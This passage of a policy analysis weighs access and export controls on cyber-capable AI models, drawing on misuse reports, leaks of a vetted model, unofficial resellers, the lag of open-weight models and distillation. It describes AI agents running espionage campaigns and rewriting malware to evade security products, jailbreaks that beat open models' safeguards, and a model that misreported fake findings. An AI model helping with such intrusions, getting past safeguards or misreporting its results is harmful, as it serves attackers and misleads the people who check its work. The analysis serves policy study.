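No one has published a count of cyberattacks that compares the weeks before, during and after the shutdown. The available evidence is testimony from people who opposed the order. Moussouris writes that the cut-off inconvenienced adversaries but did not slow them, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. Her explanation is plausible, but she gives no data. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals do not care what they may export. In a demonstration, he had used a less powerful Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware. A weaker model was therefore enough for an expert to carry out one kind of attack, but the demonstration is not evidence of what criminals did in June.

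There is equally little evidence of harm before the order. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass of Fable's safeguards that had led to a harmful result. The model had been on sale for only three days, so attackers had little time to build anything around it, and victims often discover an intrusion long after it begins.

Even perfect records would have limited value, because the order could not have delayed anyone by much. Attackers could have got Fable 5 on 9 June and again on 1 July, so the order delayed them by at most about 19 days, and defenders lost the model for the same period. In the formula for net effect, d for attackers could hardly exceed T for defenders, so the shutdown itself could do net good only if attackers would have done more harm with the model in those weeks than defenders would have prevented with it. The balance was probably worse for Mythos 5, because nearly all its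 authorised users were defenders, unless officials were right that a hostile group had got in among them.

The episode is much better evidence about how such a control works. A hosted provider can cut off all its customers in under five hours. The burden on compliant users starts immediately and can outlast the rule, as the stricter classifier did. This supports the critics' second premise, that compliant users lose the model, and part of their third, that some of those users are defenders.

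But the order did not test whether determined actors would have obtained an equivalent of a restricted model, because they already had several good ones that nobody withheld. A fair test would need a model that could do something important that no other available model could, and a control that kept it from attackers long enough for them to notice its absence. Anthropic could use its own records to answer the smaller question of how would-be attackers responded to the order. If blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8 jumped on 13 June and fell back in July, that would suggest that some would-be attackers had switched to that model. If total misuse across Anthropic's models fell, some may have given up or gone to another company.

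### Steps short of a shutdown

Rasser, a technology analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, proposes a law that would give officials a range of options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards would require a repair and monitoring. If a model moderately increased what a misuser could do, the developer would have to restrict access and keep fuller logs. A dangerous capability behind weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions, and an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. A new agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, and a temporary order could follow. The order would lapse if the agency didn't issue a written decision within 30 days.

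If Anthropic described the bypass correctly, the June case belonged on the lowest step of Rasser's plan. It ended with roughly the response that step calls for, a repair and a promise of closer cooperation, but only after a worldwide shutdown. Rasser's plan would not guarantee a shorter interruption, since a temporary order could last longer than the 18-day June interruption while the agency finished its decision. The plan's main advantage is that someone other than the developer or a competitor would have to confirm the danger first.

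The plan also depends on an agency that can do the work. Rasser wants to build the plan around CAISI, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. CAISI has experience, having carried out more than 40 model evaluations, but three days is very little time for a small team to judge a disputed finding about a new model.

Officials would also need an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion is close to h in the formula, the extra harm a person could do compared with the next best tool. Under such a scale, officials would have had to consider what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could already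 do. Developers should not be the only ones to apply the scale, because they have a commercial interest in low scores.

### Vetted access and the people it leaves out

Vetted access does more to separate defenders from attackers, since it lets defenders keep a model that others never get. Project Glasswing began in April with 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and soon added about 40 American software companies. In June it grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, though some counts are closer to 200. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and has a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. RUSI traces the approach to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners first.

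Giving large software makers early access does little for a hospital with unusual equipment or a small company that wrote its own software. Moussouris expects that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that even approved users need a large budget. The stricter classifier on Fable 5 makes exclusion from the programme more harmful, because Fable 5 is the only Anthropic model of similar quality that excluded defenders can use.

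Other users are excluded because of their nationality. Foreign diplomats complained to Kerry that Glasswing was at first open only to US participants. Every organisation that regained Mythos 5 under the exemptions of 26 June was also American. A European bank that attackers target with the same tools had to wait, even if Anthropic had already vetted it. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a trusted-partner scheme that would extend exemptions to allies. That would undo some of the harm to European defenders, but Chatham House warns that it would also widen the gap between countries inside and outside the scheme. Attackers could then concentrate on the countries outside.

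RUSI is more concerned about who decides. Companies set their own tiers, security researchers say they do not always know what kind of access they have, and the American government uses a classified threshold. Someone denied access may have no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Independent evaluators have a related problem, because the European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate access" for them without defining it. The EU can at least demand access for its own evaluations under a published law.

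Vetted programmes have also leaked. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used the model regularly, reportedly not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg revealed the leak later that month. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

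David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 or so companies. He also concluded that if a random chat group could get in, China must have too. That is a guess, but a plausible one, since an intelligence service has more money and patience than hobbyists do. The leak shows that vetting companies is not enough when their staff and contractors can also reach the model. It was less damaging than a theft of the weights would have been, because the group was using a hosted model and Anthropic could still cut off its access after finding how it got in.

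The Korean case was a different kind of failure, if it was one at all, because SK Telecom had permission to use Mythos. The dispute was about whether the company should have had that permission. Anthropic withdrew it soon after the government asked, and the other partners kept theirs. Officials therefore knew, weeks before the June order, that a vetted programme could remove one suspect customer without shutting out everyone else.

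## Restricted models in the hands of spies, criminals and ordinary buyers

The online chat group that got into Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly attacked nobody, but others who evaded access controls have carried out attacks. Since late 2025, AI companies and government agencies have described spies and criminals using AI models, many of which were hosted by providers that forbid such use. One well-documented case is enough to show that a control can fail, but not how often it fails or how long it delayed people first. These cases therefore don't prove, as critics claim, that determined actors get what they want.

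### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its hosted coding agent to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them. Anthropic does not offer its models in China and forbids all customers from hacking, so the group got around its rules on both who may use the models and what they may use them for.

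Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, so the figure measures labour rather than skill. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some outside security experts doubted the estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who found that the group relied largely on simple open-source tools, and that the coordination and volume were new. The model also reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so people had to check its results.

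States already employ skilled hackers. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, the model probably let them attack more targets at once rather than do things they could not do before.

The group obtained access, but it was using Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic eventually detected its sustained activity. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider could have seen or interrupted the campaign. But detection came too late for the organisations the group had already entered. Closing an AI account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to the victims' systems on to other teams.

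We can't tell from this case how much the control delayed the group, because Anthropic does not say when the group first tried to open an account or how many attempts failed. The control was also fairly weak, since the model was on general sale and the group only had to look like an ordinary customer. Getting a model that a company gives only to vetted partners should be harder, though the April leak shows it is possible.

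### Spies and criminals in 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operators used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also had AI agents test their malware against security products and rewrite it if it was detected. This was closer to steady use at scale than the Chinese campaign, because the model had become part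 of the group's routine.

The criminals included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them used AI agents to do nearly all the work of copying login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Affiliates also stole the keys that some victims used to connect their software to AI models, and used one for further attacks for about three weeks. Checking the identity of new customers would not have prevented this, because the key belonged to a genuine customer.

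Some of the people in the report worked without the backing of a state or gang. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, they included a lone activist who targeted European political parties and two undergraduates at a Chinese university. The students' automated search produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Controls did not stop the activist or the students, although they are supposed to work best against people with few resources.

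The strongest evidence for controls is that, apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or of Mythos-class models, which had the strictest safeguards or the fewest users. The other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

Several other things could explain that result. Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos had few users who might misuse it. Because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifier blocks, an attacker who tried Fable might appear in the records as a user of Opus. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it can report only what it detected. A better comparison would measure attempted attacks per million requests to each model, with requests that Fable passed to Opus counted separately.

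Anthropic has also published an analysis of a larger group, 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The researchers scored each user from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

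They also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28 (where 1 is a perfect match). If unskilled users can be nearly as dangerous as skilled ones once they have a model, a check that stops only the unskilled may prevent more harm than critics assume.

### Open models or restricted ones?

Reports from government agencies cover attacks with any company's model. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

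The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, software that directs an AI model through the steps of an attack. Attackers combined these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

An attacker who buys illicit access to a hosted model has evaded a control, and the provider may still be able to detect the attack and cut off access, whereas one who downloads an open-weight model may have broken no access rule. Some attackers may have chosen open models because hosted ones kept refusing their requests or providers kept closing their accounts. In that case the controls affected them but did not stop the attacks. The NCSC does not say how many attackers used each kind of model.

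On 5 December the FBI issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI said that since at least October attackers had used AI against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The warning's technical description names one framework, Artex, but no AI model. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

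None of these sources gives the share of attacks that used restricted models. Adding up companies' reports would not produce it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each see only misuse of models on their own systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC predicted that most groups, apart from the most capable states, would use or adapt both commercial and open-source models. Although this is only a forecast, it suggests that company reports miss a good deal of misuse.

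Even when an attacker used a hosted model, an export control may not have failed. A criminal in a country the provider serves can open an account legally and then lie about the purpose. One of the ShinyHunters operators spoke French and may well have lived in such a country. A ban on foreign users would not stop an attacker at home, but better monitoring might. A useful count would therefore start with a sample of victims and record which model each attacker used, whether the attacker was allowed to have it, and how the attacker got it. Victims can rarely supply this, because they usually see the attack on their network but not the conversation with the model. Investigators would need the attackers' computers or the providers' records.

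The NCSC's other findings suggest that the choice of model may have mattered little in this wave of attacks. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The attacks were also easy to detect, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency had seen. The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. A model some way behind the best can provide those, so withholding only the best models would probably not have prevented most of this increase.

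### What buyers of unofficial access receive

Many people who evade access controls want the model for ordinary work and have no wish to harm anyone. Either they live in a country the provider does not serve, or they cannot afford the official price. They break the provider's rules, so they fall between compliant users and attackers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what such people receive. The researchers, most of them at CISPA, a German information security research centre, searched the code accompanying scientific papers for unofficial services. They found 17, which 187 papers had used. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

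Between September and December 2025 the team tested eight models through each of three popular services, making 24 combinations. They checked each model's identity by comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46 per cent) failed this check. In a trial on models the team could already identify, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of genuine models and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, so its errors probably don't explain most of the failures.

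However, the headline figure overstates how often barred customers failed to get an American model. Six of the 24 tests were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model weights are public. Of the 18 tests of OpenAI and Google models, seven failed. In four of those seven, the answers most resembled a newer or larger model from the same company, and in the other three they resembled a small open-weight Chinese model. So in 15 of the 18 tests, the customer apparently reached a model from the right American company, though not always the right model. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a match supports an identification but does not prove it.

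Buyers who reached the right model through an unofficial service could still get much worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of questions from a medical licensing test correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three unofficial ones, even though all three had passed the identity check for this model. Its score on a legal reasoning test fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services saved money by cutting the amount of reasoning the model did before answering, but could not confirm it.

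Other results were much better. On mathematics and science tests, one of the three services trailed the official ones by less than three percentage points on average. The team tested only three services over a few months and does not claim that these results apply to the other 14.

### Low prices and hidden costs

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models resell for 70 to 90 per cent below the official prices. Qian concludes that blocking access raises its cost but rarely stops determined users. Her figures suggest that barred buyers, at least, do not bear that cost in money, which counts against the claim that controls raise the cost of evasion.

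Poor quality may offset part of the discount. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task in about 36 per cent of attempts. An unofficial version that gets each step right only 85 per cent of the time succeeds in about 4 per cent. The buyer then needs roughly nine times as many attempts for each success, which would cancel nearly all of a 90 per cent discount. On short tasks, the unofficial version would still be much cheaper per success.

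Nobody has measured this trade-off directly. Qian's prices are for Anthropic's models in 2026, while the CISPA team tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in late 2025. Some of the services the team examined gave no discount, including one that charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5 but returned answers resembling those of a small open model. Across the 24 tests, price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest relationship. Buyers therefore had no obvious way to get reliable access by paying more.

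The unreliability of unofficial services may matter less to attackers than to honest buyers. An intruder soon finds out whether a stolen password works and can try again if it doesn't. But a researcher who attributes results to the wrong model may never find out, and nor may people who rely on the paper. Zhang and colleagues worry particularly about AI safety studies, because a test run through an unofficial service may measure a different model from the one the study names.

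They also tested how the models responded to harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards, and scored how harmful the answers were, with 0 meaning harmless. With one kind of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the unofficial ones, so a malicious customer would have received less help from the unofficial services. For other models the differences were smaller and went in both directions. An unofficial seller can also read whatever its customers send, which could expose a company's trade secrets or give a stranger evidence against a criminal.

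A large number of harmless buyers could make evasion easier for attackers. A provider that bars a whole country creates many customers for unofficial access, and a criminal can use the same sellers as a student. Chicago's illegal gun market, by contrast, was hard to use partly because it was so small. Zhang and colleagues propose cheaper official access for academics, and collaborations in which a colleague in a permitted country runs the tests. If these drew away enough honest buyers, the unofficial market might shrink and become harder for criminals to use. This is only a guess based on the gun market, and it would be wrong if criminals alone could keep the sellers in business.

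### People who never appear in the reports

These reports, like any record of detected evaders, leave out both the people who gave up and the attackers nobody caught. Guru and colleagues narrowed the record further by including only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, which probably left out many people whom the safeguards stopped at the first request. The success of those who remain therefore doesn't indicate what share of all would-be attackers succeed.

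Providers could partly estimate how many attackers their restrictions deter. According to Qian, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo identity document and a live selfie in April 2026. The company should know how many people left when asked. It could compare the share who left among users whose earlier requests looked like preparation for an attack with the share among users whose requests looked harmless. If the share was much higher in the suspicious group, the check probably deterred some attackers from using that service. But some would have gone to another provider or downloaded an open model, so the number who left would be an upper limit on the number who gave up altogether.

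The CISPA audit comes closer to a proper count, because it started with papers rather than people a provider had caught. The team initially found 92 research projects that used hosted models, and 21 of them used at least one unofficial service. That share is weak evidence of how well the restrictions worked, since many of the 92 teams could presumably buy access officially. A better study would cover only researchers in barred countries and count how many turned to unofficial services and how many to open models. Even that would miss abandoned projects, because they produced no paper.

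## How far behind are the models that anyone can get?

An attacker who can download a good enough model does not need a stolen account or an unofficial seller. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restriction no longer delays anyone who can run the open model. The lag between open and closed models therefore limits what any access control can achieve. Estimates of this lag from 2026 range from about two to seven months, partly because researchers measure different things.

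### Three months or seven?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on one scale. It compares each open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, so the best one was then 93 days behind.

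The first figure measures how long open models took to catch up. The second measures how dated the best open model had become, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. An estimate of the second kind can therefore be months longer if it is published just before a major open release rather than just after, even if open models are catching up as fast as ever.

The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. On that index, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch published this on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, which may explain part of the difference from Raschka's figure. But Epoch also finds shorter lags when it measures general ability.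 Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions were secret. This result is a reason to treat short lags on public tests with caution, although the secret tests may simply have covered skills that open models lacked.

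A gap between models also seems to vanish once every good model gets nearly full marks on a test. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, divides test results into eras and scores each model against the best result of its era. By that measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of attempts, rather than by test scores. Length here means how long a task takes a person. Using data from the evaluator METR, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind. It also estimates that the task length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla makes open software and argues for open AI, but its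 figure is close to Epoch's.

Mozilla estimates a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model at the frontier would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier.

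Britain's AI Security Institute has published the most detailed estimate for cybersecurity. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But in a long attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

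The longer task is closer to what an intruder does, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because there are few simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a plan for long enough. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

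Some commentators had already concluded that restricting the best models was pointless. In late June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance no longer believed anyone could limit powerful offensive AI to benign users. Around that time CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot launched a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before its weights were released.

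The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. Models get credit for intermediate stages. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any command on the target. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

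The table combines their results with the leading models' average on ExploitBench, from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and GLM-5.2's result on the last stage, from the news site The Decoder.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
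| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, of 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 earned all of its 32 per cent in the earlier stages. An incomplete attack is of little use to an intruder, so the practical gap for someone who wants to take over a browser was wider than the gap in scores. At least in July, restricting the best American models still withheld a capability that no open model offered.

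The gap in the network attack mattered less. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which matches the best American models' success rate in a single attempt. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's rate precisely. The simulation also makes repeated attempts look easier than they are, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failure. But a gang that tries many small, badly protected companies can accept that risk.

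The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The assessment therefore compares what an attacker could get from Kimi K3 with what an attacker might get from an American model after defeating its filters.

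### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open models improved quickly after July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld the weights for two weeks while approved security partners evaluated the model. This is a rare case where the delay can be measured almost directly from the dates, since Z.ai could presumably have published the weights at launch.

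In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models could now build complete attacks on their own, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work at Anthropic and credit its restricted release with giving defenders a head start. Epoch's index suggests a wider gap. If GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models by the index's six to seven months at launch, it matched those of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

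In a report that Epoch lists for late October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. If attackers can learn of a flaw from its fix, browser makers also have to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it. Browsers had seemed likely to gain the most from a short delay because their makers repair flaws quickly.

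The newest assessment, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), came out on 8 December and tested the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later, so the lag was just under five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July while open models have become more capable.

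Uren was therefore about four months early. By November, anyone with the means to run Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5 could. This result does not cover every skill, since the institute tested network attacks and Kimi K3's main weakness had been in building exploits. Anthropic also had a more capable model than Mythos 5 by then, so withholding the newest models could still deny attackers some capabilities.

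### Who can run an open model

Published weights help only people who can run them, but running them costs too little to deter even a poor attacker. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 could always solve, it cost 28 cents a task, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

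These are roughly the costs of renting the model from someone else, who may keep records and answer to the police. Attackers who want privacy need their own computers. Even compressed to half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, costing several hundred thousand dollars. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on two. A state can easily afford to run either model, and a successful extortion gang could run the smaller one without much trouble.

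An amateur with a gaming computer has to wait for models small enough to run on it. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that such models were a year or less behind the best closed models. The lag is therefore longest for people who have little money and want to keep their requests private.

### Why the lag is not the delay

How long the lag delays someone depends on whether they can use the closed models. Most of the closed models in these comparisons were on public sale, and Raschka counted only those that were. Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5.1 on its first day, but someone whom Anthropic barred, and who could not get around the bar, would have had to wait 64 days for an open model that matched it.

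For Mythos 5, nearly everyone was in the second position. A criminal who could not get into the vetted programme waited almost five months for a model with comparable skill at network attacks. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold Mythos 5 to the public without safeguards, the vetting caused that whole delay. If it would have sold the model with strict filters, as it did with Fable 5, the vetting made less difference, because the filters would have blocked many of the criminal's requests.

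An attacker may do better with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that refuses, so filters on closed models can make an open model the attacker's best option before its scores match theirs. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time and never worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found the same weakness in open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dangerous biology tasks it was given. Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks AISI gave it.

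Closed laboratories also keep some models private, as Raschka notes, so the true lag between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in models that anyone can get may be longer than his figures. Export controls are only one possible cause of that lag.

Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, offers a rough comparison. Amazon is an American company that can buy as many advanced chips as it can pay for, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese company that faces American restrictions on both chips and models, had been 64 days behind. Two models are a small sample, and Amazon may have cared more about a low price than a top score. But an open model can trail by about six months without any export controls, so controls may not explain all of the Chinese lag.

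Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. A company that gives its weights away has less to sell. If that is right, open models could fall further behind because their developers run short of money, and supporters of export controls might credit the controls instead.

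### Distillation

Access controls on a hosted model can also affect how quickly rivals build an open equivalent. A rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Attackers who use the rival's model may then benefit from those answers without dealing with the American provider.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. More American accusations followed in April. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

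Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Many developers do use it, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is that these companies evaded limits on who may use the models and broke terms that forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months distillation saves. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official's government was considering penalties, and the other two may have wanted to protect the companies' reputations.

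Suppose each of the 16 million alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration. Together they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. That is too little to replace the bulk of a model's training. But distillation could still help a great deal in the last stages, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen data to teach a model to reason and use tools.

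The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building exploits. This is plausible, because a developer who distills a model can learn only from the answers it gives, and American providers block many requests for exploits. A model trained on those answers might imitate the original well in ordinary programming but badly in hacking. If so, the filters that annoy defenders would also have slowed the spread of attack skills to open models.

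But GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits a month after the Kimi K3 assessment. Either Z.ai found a way to collect the missing answers, or it taught the model those skills itself. If Z.ai taught the skills itself, blocking distillation delays only the skills that a rival finds hard to teach, and only until it learns how. To help distinguish these explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and measure how much computing power the second copy needs to catch up.

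### Chips, smuggling and rented computers

Graylin and Rosenwasser think that American chip controls failed to stop the gap from narrowing, and may have made it narrow faster by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and then give its models away.

Scarcity can make engineers more economical with computing power, but methods that save it are even more useful to a company with plenty of it, and Chinese developers often publish theirs, so American laboratories can adopt them. The controls would have helped China on balance only if scarcity produced more progress than the missing chips would have. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company and that money never had been.

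The usual reply to critics, that the gap might have closed completely without controls, is as hard to prove as the critics' claim that the controls failed. But the early controls were a weak test of what strict ones can do. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that SemiAnalysis found level with GPT-4o, on about 2,000 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall just within the 2022 American limits, and selling it to China was legal until the government tightened the rules a year later. Some of the progress that critics cite therefore came from chips that the controls allowed.

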